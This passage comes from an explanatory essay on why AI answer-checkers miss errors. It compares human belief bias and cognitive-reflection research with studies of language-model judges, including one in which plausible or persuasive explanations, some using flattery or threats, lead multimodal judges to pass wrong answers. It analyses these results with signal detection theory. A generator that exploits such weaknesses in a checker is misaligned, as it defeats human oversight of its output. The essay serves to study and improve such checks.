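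Kellen and Dubé later worked together on a 2018 paper by Trippas and colleagues, which pooled 22 studies with 993 participants. It accounted for differences between people and between problems, which earlier work had often averaged over. Overall, believability did not affect how well people told valid from invalid arguments, but the effect varied with people's reasoning ability.

Other results support the same explanation. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) found that believability changed people's criterion for accepting an argument but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, even when one group saw believable conclusions and another saw unbelievable ones. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms side by side and were asked to choose the valid one.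 Belief bias disappeared, as expected if it comes from a general readiness to accept arguments, which would give people no reason to choose one over the other.

Plausibility sometimes affects a checker's accuracy as well as its criterion for accepting an answer. In an experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde, described in *The SDT model of belief bias*, believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias* also lists higher cognitive ability and unlimited time among the conditions under which believability affects accuracy. A deliberate checker is supposed to work under these conditions, so it would be unsafe to assume that plausibility leaves its accuracy unchanged.

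The 1983 data may be another exception. For the third experiment, the formulas give a *d*′ of about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. These rough figures come from the pooled answers of 32 students and assume that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in strength. They are weaker evidence than the 22 studies, but a change in the criterion alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

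Even when discriminability stays the same, the data can't show that people deliberately lower their standards. Trippas and colleagues point out that a believable conclusion might instead make every argument seem stronger, whether valid or invalid. If it strengthens both equally, the acceptance rates change exactly as they would if the criterion had moved. "Criterion shift" therefore best describes the errors, not what the person is doing.

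### Belief bias in language models

Language models make similar errors on the same kind of problem. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible combinations of premises. They tested ten models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and measured the bias as a content effect:

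content effect = ½ [(*A*₁ − *A*₂) + (*A*₃ − *A*₄)]

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the model's accuracy on valid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions, respectively, and *A*₃ and *A*₄ are its accuracy on invalid arguments with implausible and plausible conclusions, respectively. The result is the average amount by which a plausible conclusion raises the acceptance rate. It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the model accepts every argument with a plausible conclusion and rejects all others.

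The next table converts their accuracy figures into acceptance rates and sets them beside the third human experiment:

| Reasoner | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1983 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step-by-step reasoning | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% | 0.10 |
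| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B, step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 93% | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |

The table shows the same pattern in the models as in the students, but more weakly. The two groups judged different syllogisms, so this doesn't mean that these models reason better than people. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the pattern, and the content effect was significantly lower with reasoning across the ten models.

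Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity just before it gave a verdict, and subtracted the average for "invalid" verdicts from the average for "valid" ones. The resulting vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the model's judgments of whether single statements were true.

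The two directions were similar. In the two models above, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for two other distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless, had a similarity to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13. Models and prompts with more similar directions tended to show larger content effects.

To test whether the overlap affects verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues added the plausibility vector to a model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model judged validity. This reversed a large share of the verdicts at some of the later layers. The validity vector had the same effect on judgments of truth. So a signal for "this is true" can produce the verdict "this follows". This is a plausible mechanism for the bias, although the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for all of it. It is unclear why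 step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect without making the two vectors significantly less similar.

Finally, they tried to remove the bias from immediate answers. They subtracted a model's average activity when judging truth from its average activity when judging validity, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many errors as before, but the errors depended less on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.21 to 0.04 and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure is the same as the one for step-by-step reasoning in that model, so it may be a copying error.

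### Plausible explanations and multimodal judges

A syllogism tests whether a model confuses truth with validity, but most checkers have to decide whether an answer is right, and the generator often supplies an explanation with it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect 14 checkers, or "judges", that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". It had no answer key, so it had to check the answer against the image.

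The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, answered them all, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Cai and colleagues then kept each image, question and answer the same and changed only the text that came with the answer:

- A plain justification, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterwards to support its answer.
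- The reasoning that it had produced along with the answer.
- A persuasive argument, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery, threats or claims of expert endorsement.
- Generic filler that sounded like an explanation but contained nothing about the question.
- Reasoning about a different question from the same field.

The filler and the mismatched reasoning were controls. If any added text made judges more lenient, these should have done so too. The table gives averages for the 14 judges, with changes in *c* and *d*′ relative to no explanation:

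| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *c* | Change in *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

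A plain justification lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, and the original reasoning lowered it by 13.8 points. Adding persuasive techniques did not lower it further on average. Threats, which other models rated the most rhetorical technique, and dense information, which they rated the least, lowered rejection by similar amounts. Even judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with the filler.

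The formulas show what kind of change this was. Without an explanation, *z*(42.4%) is −0.19 and *z*(23.3%) is −0.73:

*d*′ = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54

*c* = ½ (−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46

With the original reasoning attached, *z*(28.6%) is −0.57 and *z*(11.7%) is −1.19:

*d*′ = −0.57 + 1.19 = 0.62

*c* = ½ (−0.57 − 1.19) = −0.88

The criterion falls by 0.42, while discriminability hardly changes. These figures are approximate because *z* is nonlinear, so applying it to average rates doesn't give the average of the judges' own values. Cai and colleagues calculated *c* and *d*′ for each judge and averaged the results, giving the changes of −0.45 and +0.09 in the table.

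The original reasoning did not clearly improve the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d*′). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.10 to +0.31, and *d*′ rose for about half the judges and fell for the others. But 12 of the 14 judges became more willing to accept answers (a shift in criterion). Mismatched reasoning made all 14 less willing to accept them, again without a clear change in average *d*′. The judges therefore seem to have responded more to whether the text supported the answer than to whether the image did.

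The problem barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With the original reasoning attached, the average judge accepted about 13 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about 10 more of the 84 right ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it caught fewer errors.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the effect. Cai and colleagues also used 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini could answer nearly all the questions, but it also rejected fewer wrong answers when they came with an argument.

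On the main questions, two judges did not pass more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5–67.7% with one. Its criterion moved slightly towards rejection, by about the same amount for plausible explanations and for filler, so the content of the explanation seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from rejecting 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, but because it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when given text that resembled an explanation, even filler. On a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes, Luna did become more lenient, with its rejection rate falling from 75% to about 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within two points of its starting rate.

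Skill at the task doesn't explain the difference between judges. Luna answered only 47% of the main questions correctly on its own. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% correctly, more than any other judge, yet the rate at which it rejected wrong answers fell by 10 points when it saw the original reasoning.

The study is a limited test of slow, deliberate checking because the commercial models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and none of the 14 is among the strongest current models. Cai and colleagues did ask six open models to reason step by step before giving a verdict. When these models reasoned first, a plausible explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.10–0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when they gave a verdict at once. But reasoning also raised the rating of wrong answers that had no explanation, from 0.56 to 0.62, so wrong answers with explanations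 were rated slightly higher than without reasoning.

The effect may be larger in practice than in the main test. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into a single response, as most models do, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20–0.23. Stronger generators may worsen the problem if their wrong answers come with more coherent reasoning.

### What a stricter threshold can repair

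If a plausible explanation moves the criterion towards acceptance, the obvious remedy is to move it back. The simplest way is to tell the checker to be strict. Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence instructions on ten of the judges, using persuasive explanations:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
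| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warning the judges about the explanation did almost nothing. Telling them to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points lost. Two small Gemma models accounted for about three-quarters of that average gain, and most of the other judges barely changed. One of the two, Gemma 3-12B, rejected 49% of wrong answers, up from 26%, but it also rejected 25% of correct answers, up from 10%.

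Asking judges to find their own answer first recovered only 3 points. The judges had to reply with a single letter, which left them little or no room to work out an answer, so this may underestimate the benefit of solving first.

A developer can also change the threshold directly, for example by accepting only answers that the judge rates "definitely correct". Even this setting, the strictest on the four-point scale, would have let through 41% of the wrong answers that came with a plain justification and 33% of those with no explanation.

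Signal detection theory gives an estimate of what further strictness would cost. The next table takes the average judge's *d*′ of 0.62 with reasoning attached, and compares it with a hypothetical checker whose *d*′ is 2:

| Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected if *d*′ is 0.62 | Right answers rejected if *d*′ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (as measured) | 12% | Under 1% |
| 42% (as without an explanation) | 21% | 1% |
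| 80% | 59% | 12% |
| 90% | 75% | 24% |

A stricter threshold can therefore undo the effect of the explanation, but only by raising false rejections from 12% to 21%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the generator is wrong. If 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, the stricter threshold catches about 14 more errors and rejects about 80 more right answers. To justify the change, a missed error would have to be nearly six times as harmful as a false rejection.

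The larger problem is that the judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones even before they saw an explanation. To catch 80% of errors, the average judge would have to reject more than half of the right answers. Changing how readily judges accept answers can't fix that. Similarly, removing most of the content effect from Qwen2.5-32B left its accuracy almost unchanged.

If a developer sets the checker's threshold using answers without explanations and the generator later starts adding them, the checker will pass more wrong answers at that threshold, even though neither the checker nor the quality of the answers has changed. The developer would detect this by testing the checker on wrong answers with and without explanations, as long as they record false acceptances and false rejections separately.

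Another option is to hide the explanation from the checker. Without it, the average judge would have rejected 42.4% of wrong answers instead of 28.6%, but also 23.3% of right answers instead of 11.7%. A stricter threshold would have had a similar effect. Hiding the explanation would be a bad choice for a judge such as Luna, which did better on the main questions when it saw the explanation, and it is impossible if the checker's job is to examine the reasoning.

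Better evidence, unlike a stricter threshold, can reduce both kinds of error. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, *d*′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. With no explanation, these judges rejected a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, by 17 percentage points with the real image and 6 with a blank one. The image helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones, though a plausible explanation could still change their verdicts.

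## Is a missed error a matter of too little thinking?

A developer can easily make a checker think longer, even when better evidence is hard to find. Many language models have a setting that limits how long they reason before they answer, and the developer can raise that limit. Doing so is worthwhile if the checker misses errors because it thinks too little. Psychologists have often explained human errors this way, but experiments support the explanation only in part.

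### Cognitive miserliness

In Stanovich's account, cognitive miserliness can keep a person from deliberating at all, from overriding an answer that seems wrong, or from looking beyond the first way of seeing the problem that comes to mind. More effort should help most when someone hasn't deliberated at all, but it may do nothing for someone who sees the problem in only one way. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a person who keeps confirming that $1.00 and 10 cents make $1.10 is rechecking the part of the answer that was already right. More thinking also won't reveal an error if the person lacks the mindware, meaning the learned knowledge and strategies, to see it.

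The usual measure of miserliness is the Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of three problems that Frederick published in 2005. It consists of the bat-and-ball puzzle and two others:

- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes and the right one is 5.
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The tempting answer is 24 days and the right one is 47.

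Stanovich, Toplak and Richard West once argued that low scores on this test reveal miserliness and have nothing to do with gaps in knowledge. They later accepted that the test depends at least moderately on mindware, because some people find the arithmetic much easier than others.

### Do wrong answers come from hurrying?

If people fail the test because they stop thinking too soon, wrong answers should come faster than right ones. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 undergraduates at two English universities. People who took longer got more problems right, but the correlation was only 0.18, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores.

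| Problem | Right answers | Tempting wrong answers | Other wrong answers | Did right answers take longer than tempting ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 117 | 259 | 15 | Yes |
| Widgets | 119 | 209 | 63 | No clear difference |
| Lily pads | 163 | 179 | 49 | No clear difference |

Only the results for the bat-and-ball puzzle fit the miser account. On the lily pad puzzle, students who answered faster tended to have higher scores on the whole test. The tempting wrong answers weren't especially quick either. Their median times were around 19 to 25 seconds, which includes reading the problem and typing the answer but is still long enough for some thought.

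Stupple and colleagues suggest that some people may use that time to doubt the tempting answer and try to work out a better one, falling back on the first when they fail. Others may look for reasons to justify the tempting answer. On the widget and lily-pad problems, people who gave some other wrong answer tended to take longest, and the researchers call them "cognitive wastrels" because they put a lot of effort into a method that didn't work.

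Response times can't show which of these a person did, or what would have happened if they had thought for longer. Experiments that slow people down are better evidence. In one series that Stupple and colleagues describe, Thompson and others made the test harder to read. People took longer but generally did no better. In two of the experiments, only the more able participants seemed to benefit, and other researchers have treated even that result with caution.

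### Warnings, hints and printed answers

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tried much harder to make people reconsider. Their 2023 article, *The formation and revision of intuitions*, covers 59 studies with 72,310 participants, according to the forum post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*. Most of the studies concern the bat-and-ball puzzle.

They started with warnings. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes the article at length and gives these results for the main interventions:

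| What the researchers added to the puzzle | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to be careful | 3,219 (five studies, four kinds of warning) | From 9 points worse to 17 points better |
| A hint that the answer is not 10 cents | 7,766 (eight studies) | 16 to 23 points better |
| A request to consider the right answer | 2,002 | 31% solved it |
| An instruction to enter the right answer | 1,001 | 77% did so |

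The simplest warning, that many people miss the problem, raised the share of right answers from 13% to 23%. The hint helped more, raising the share by 17 to 23 points when separate groups saw the problem with and without it, and by 16 to 22 points when people answered first and then could revise.

But many people still failed after the hint, and in some studies most did. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd writes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents even after the researchers ruled it out. Meyer and Frederick therefore divide people who first answer 10 cents into the "careless", who find the right answer once they know 10 cents is wrong, and the "hopeless", who can't or won't.

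The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where the puzzle stated the answer and asked people to type it in, and 23% still got it wrong. According to *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, 18% entered the tempting answer. Some of them probably skipped the line that gave the solution, so this is weak evidence about reasoning. Still, they must have read enough of the puzzle to do the easy subtraction, then apparently stopped taking in information.

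*The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from the business school at Meyer's university, CUHK, describes another experiment, this one on checking itself. The researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. A second group worked out the prices from the puzzle, and most people arrived at the same wrong figures. Both groups then had to say whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group said they did, but three-quarters of the people who had produced the prices themselves tried to argue that they did.

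Everyone had to do the same subtraction, so a lack of arithmetic skill can't explain the result. The second group's errors probably didn't come from a few unusually weak reasoners either, since most people get this puzzle wrong. Producing the answer themselves seems to have made people worse at checking it. If the same holds for AI, a model reviewing its own answer should miss errors that it would catch in someone else's, however long it spends on the review. The human experiment can't establish that, but a developer could test it by showing a model the same wrong answer, presented in one trial as its own work and in another as a different model's.

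Meyer and Frederick think people do check their answers to the puzzle, but only roughly. The wrong answer makes the bat cost 90 cents more than the ball, which is close to the required $1.00, so people accept it. If the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs only 10 cents more, the same careless subtraction makes the ball cost $1.00 and the bat 10 cents, which is obviously wrong because the bat should cost more. As the researchers reduced the price difference, people slowed down and the solution rate rose from 14% to 57%.

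A second puzzle shows the same thing in reverse. It asks what share of people smoke if one in 10 men and one in 30 women do. Only 7% of participants solved it, and most people average 10 and 30 to get one in 20. When the question gave the men's rate as 3 in 30, 49% got the right answer, one in 15, because averaging 3 and 1 happens to work. In both cases, the researchers changed what the easy calculation produced without asking anyone to think harder.

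These results leave open whether people know that something is wrong. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* reports that most people who gave the tempting answer were completely sure of it. But Stupple and colleagues cite work by De Neys, Rossi and Houdé in which people who answered 10 cents were less confident than usual. Both findings can be true if confidence drops slightly from a very high level, and a slight drop may not be enough to make people reconsider.

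CUHK Business School reports that people who solve the puzzle take much longer, and that time pressure greatly reduces the solution rate, while encouragement to take extra time has little effect. So deliberation may be necessary for many right answers without being sufficient. Likewise, if cutting a checker's reasoning makes it less accurate, a developer can't assume that adding more would make it more accurate.

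### People who are right from the start

If deliberation corrected wrong intuitions, most people who end up right would start out wrong. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* on 419 people, using Thompson's two-response method, in which participants answer quickly and then reconsider. The problems were base-rate questions and syllogisms in which the tempting answer was wrong.

Bago and De Neys took care to keep deliberation out of the first answer. Two of the four experiments set a deadline of three seconds, which is about how long other people needed just to read a problem and click on an option. Two made participants remember a pattern of dots while they answered, to tie up their working memory. Neither measure made right first answers less common. The next table pools all four experiments:

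| First answer and final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 449 (30%) | 624 (42%) |
| Wrong, then right | 151 (10%) | 88 (6%) |
| Wrong both times | 847 (57%) | 710 (48%) |
| Right, then wrong | 48 (3%) | 53 (4%) |

Of the final answers that were right, 75% on the base-rate problems and 88% on the syllogisms had been right from the start.

The same counts show that the second look was a weak check, since people were barely more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. On the base-rate problems, they corrected 15% of their wrong first answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. On the syllogisms, they corrected 11% and spoiled 8%. In signal detection terms, *d*′ was only about 0.3 for the base-rate problems and 0.2 for the syllogisms. Reconsidering raised the share of right answers from 33% to 40% on the base-rate problems and from 46% to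 48% on the syllogisms.

Each question had two options, so guessing could produce many right first answers. But on similar problems where the tempting answer was correct, people were right both times in 91% and 73% of cases, well above what guessing would give. On average, a person also showed the same pattern of first and final answers on 85% of the base-rate problems and 74% of the syllogisms.

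The bat-and-ball puzzle is more disputed. Meyer doubts a study in which many people seemed to solve it intuitively, because participants saw many versions and a lot of the "intuitive" solutions came late in the series. By then, participants may have been quickly applying a method they had already worked out. Consistent with this, a conference poster by Raoelison (2019) reports that a few people who practised on repeated versions did learn to give the right answer at once. Telling people whether they were right slowed them down but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In Byrd's think-aloud research, the rate of correct answers without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, with the bat-and-ball puzzle at the higher end.

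De Neys uses such findings against what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking* also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which limiting deliberation reduced accuracy on a wide range of bias problems only from 62% to 52%. On this view, correcting an intuition through deliberation is the exception, and a theory that makes it the main route to a right answer will fit the data badly.

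Stanovich and Toplak reply that exclusivity is "exclusively in the past" and that no recent dual-process theory of reasoning has depended heavily on it. Stanovich's own scale supports them, because at its top end practice makes the right answer come to mind first. De Neys can point to accounts that still attribute bias to a failure to correct intuition, but he admits that no experiment could rule out exclusivity completely. The theory doesn't specify how many seconds pass before deliberation begins, so a critic can always say that some deliberation contributed to the first answer.

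The argument is largely about how to describe earlier theories. More usefully for AI, good final answers may depend more on a good first answer than on the review. A developer who credits the checker with every right answer the system gives would badly overrate it. In Bago and De Neys's data, the review produced a quarter of the right answers to base-rate problems and an eighth of those to syllogisms.

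### Bias under larger reasoning budgets

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) asked whether language models become less biased as they reason for longer. The study used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a feature that should not affect the decision. For anchoring, that feature was an irrelevant number, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it.

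The models answered on a numbered scale, ten times for each version. Kraishan measured the bias on each scenario as:

*s* = *k* × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / (*n* − 1)

*M*₀ and *M*₁ are the average answers to the neutral and altered versions, and *n* is the number of points on the scale. *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. The average score for anchoring was 0.163, or a shift of about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. Since a shift in either direction is a mistake, Kraishan also compared the absolute values of the scores.

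Within each of four model families, Kraishan compared a reasoning model with one that answered directly, or with the same model when its reasoning was off. The seven models gave 12,350 responses. The reasoning models were no less biased. Their bias scores were 0.031 higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). A typical score without reasoning was about 0.26, so any benefit from reasoning is probably slight, at least on these scenarios.

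Kraishan then raised the limit on reasoning to see whether bias would fall. Developers set this limit in tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a model processes text. The models often used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed, or ignored it:

| Model | Reasoning off | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
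| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | Not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan therefore analysed how many tokens each model actually used. Bias did not reliably fall with more reasoning in any of them. It rose slightly in GPT-5.1, but that model used about the same number of tokens at every limit, so the result is effectively a comparison between some reasoning and none.

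Of the models' biases, only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in people. The framing effect ran the other way, with an average score of −0.336, and loss aversion, escalation and confirmation bias leaned the other way in all seven models. More reasoning moved Claude and GPT-5.1 slightly further from the human pattern. An auditor who looked only for human biases might see that shift as an improvement, even though the irrelevant feature was still affecting the answers.

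A simple instruction may have reduced anchoring more than extra reasoning did. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the scenario before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios. But the average drop was 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and with so few scenarios it could be chance (*p* = 0.057).

The study is better evidence against a large benefit from modest amounts of reasoning than against a benefit from reasoning in general. Five scenarios per bias are too few to settle most of the separate results. The models are at least a year old, and none is among today's strongest. Most importantly, the amount of reasoning varied little. Raising the limit from its lowest setting to its highest added about 180 tokens in Claude, two in GPT-5.1 and around 60 to 115 in the others, so the study can't show what ten times as much reasoning would do.

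The task also differs from checking, because the models made their own choices in situations with no single right answer, while a checker usually has to find a definite mistake in someone else's work. The same limitation applies to Halimeh and colleagues' study of shopping agents, in which more reasoning weakened one influence and strengthened another.

### When longer checking catches more errors

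Kraishan notes that extra computation has improved models' results in mathematics, coding and other tasks with verifiable answers. That concerns solving problems, but there is also direct evidence about checking. Averaging Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogism results over plausible and implausible conclusions gives these error rates:

| Model and method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
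|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 6.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 0.5% | 6% |

Both models made fewer errors of both kinds, which a stricter threshold alone could not achieve. The extra reasoning made Qwen2.5-32B better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, raising its *d*′ from about 1.8 to 3.3.

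By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made judges that read images more lenient towards wrong answers, whether or not the answers came with an explanation.

The results probably differed because of where the missing information was. The premises of a syllogism contain everything needed to settle whether the conclusion follows, so a model can work through the possibilities by writing out the steps. Reasoning doesn't help a judge that has misread a chart if it reasons from the misreading. Kraishan's scenarios included no calculation that would expose the bias. The two experiments used different models and measures, so this explanation is a guess, but it also fits the human results. One line of arithmetic solves the bat-and-ball puzzle, but looking at it longer doesn't help people who keep repeating the wrong line.

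This suggests giving the checker a specific step to perform. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, "subtract the ball's price from the bat's and compare the result with $1.00" is a better instruction than "think carefully". For a program, the instruction might be to trace one difficult input through the code. This works only if the developer can anticipate the kind of error and the checker can perform the step correctly.

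Developers can also run the same checker several times and reject an answer if any run rejects it. How much this helps depends on whether the misses are random. Suppose that a checker examines 100 wrong answers and passes 20. If every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing on each independent run, a second run leaves only 4. But suppose that the checker can never see what is wrong with 10 of the answers, and misses one in nine of the other 90. It still passes 20 on the first run, but a second leaves about 11, and no number of further runs gets below 10:

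| Number of runs | Wrong answers passed if all misses are random | Wrong answers passed if 10 are always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |

The 10 permanent misses resemble Meyer and Frederick's "hopeless" group, and the other misses resemble the "careless" group. These two checkers both have a false acceptance rate of 20%, so distinguishing them requires repeating the test on the same wrong answers. The developer should also repeat it on right answers, since each run is another chance to reject one. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of right answers at random would reject almost 10% of them at least once in two runs.

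A developer can test longer reasoning the same way, by running the checker on one set of labelled answers at several reasoning limits and recording its false acceptance rate, its false rejection rate and the tokens it used. If false acceptances fall and false rejections don't rise, it is worth raising the limit until the gains stop. If both rates stay flat even though the checker reasoned for longer, the errors more likely come from missing knowledge or from checking the wrong thing.

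## Why do some checkers reach the right conclusion and return the wrong verdict?

A checker can examine the right evidence, have the knowledge to recognise the error and still pass the answer. Thinking for longer may not help, because the checker already has the evidence it needs. This failure is hard to observe in people, since psychologists have to infer what someone noticed. It is sometimes easier to see in AI checkers, because a model may write out the correct conclusion and then give the opposite verdict.

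### Conflict detection without override

In 2008, De Neys and Glumicic asked people to think aloud while solving base-rate problems like the one about the nurses and doctors. Participants almost never mentioned the group sizes, which suggests that they saw no conflict between the numbers and the description. But *The effortless nature of conflict detection during thinking* (Franssens and De Neys, 2009) describes a surprise memory test that they also took. They remembered the group sizes better when these had contradicted the description than when both pointed to the same answer. This was true even of those who got every conflict problem wrong.

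Franssens and De Neys then tested whether noticing the conflict takes effort. They gave 12 problems to 74 psychology students, half of whom had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered. The dot task caused more wrong answers, but the students doing it still remembered the group sizes better on the conflict problems than on the others. Noticing a conflict therefore seems to take much less working memory than resolving it.

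Confidence ratings also suggest that people notice the conflict. In *Biased but in Doubt*, participants solved only 20% of the conflict problems, compared with 95% of similar problems without a conflict, and were about 10% less confident on the conflict problems. In *Recognizing biased reasoning*, Janssen, Velinga and colleagues (2021) found that confidence dropped both when people made decisions and when they evaluated them, and evaluating is closer to a checker's job.

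None of this shows that people knew the right answer. They may remember the numbers better only because an odd problem attracts more attention. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, argues more generally that seeing one mental process interfere with another reveals little about how the second would work on its own. Many of the experiments also used extreme group sizes, around 995 to 5, which may make the conflict unusually easy to notice. With less lopsided groups, *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* found two sets of participants, one more sensitive to conflict than the other. Many people probably sense that something is wrong, but fewer may have worked out what it is.

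### Rationalization and selective laziness

Someone who starts deliberating after reaching an answer may defend the answer instead of testing it. The psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans called this rationalization in a 1976 paper, a year after publishing a paper that Evans and Stanovich count among the origins of dual-process theory. In rationalization, a person chooses intuitively and then makes up a reason. If people do this, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that they checked anything.

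Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people would accept their own reasons if they thought someone else had written them. Their second experiment had 174 participants and three stages:

1. Participants gave quick, intuitive answers to five syllogisms.
2. They wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer if they wished.
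3. They saw each problem again, with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer in response.

On one problem in the third stage, the researchers secretly swapped the answers. They presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and told the participant that they had originally chosen a different answer. Afterwards, 46% of participants said that they had noticed a swap. The table shows how the others treated the swapped problem:

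| How the participant saw the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| As their own, while arguing for it | 20% | 24% |
| As someone else's, with the same argument | 69% | 43% |

While arguing for their own answers, people were no more likely to drop a wrong one than a right one. When they thought their own arguments were someone else's, they rejected 58% of them, and rejected the bad ones more often. In signal detection terms, *d*′ rose from about zero to 0.7 and the criterion moved towards rejection. The share of right answers rose from 43% to 64%. Similarly, the 237 participants in the first experiment rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

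Besides changing the apparent author, the swap told people that they had chosen a different answer, which gave them a reason to resist the argument. Trouche and colleagues think that people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and only superficially when they agree. If so, disagreement may matter more than who wrote the argument. People who had solved the problem were about twice as likely to notice the swap, so the table over-represents those who had got it wrong.

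### The self-correction blind spot

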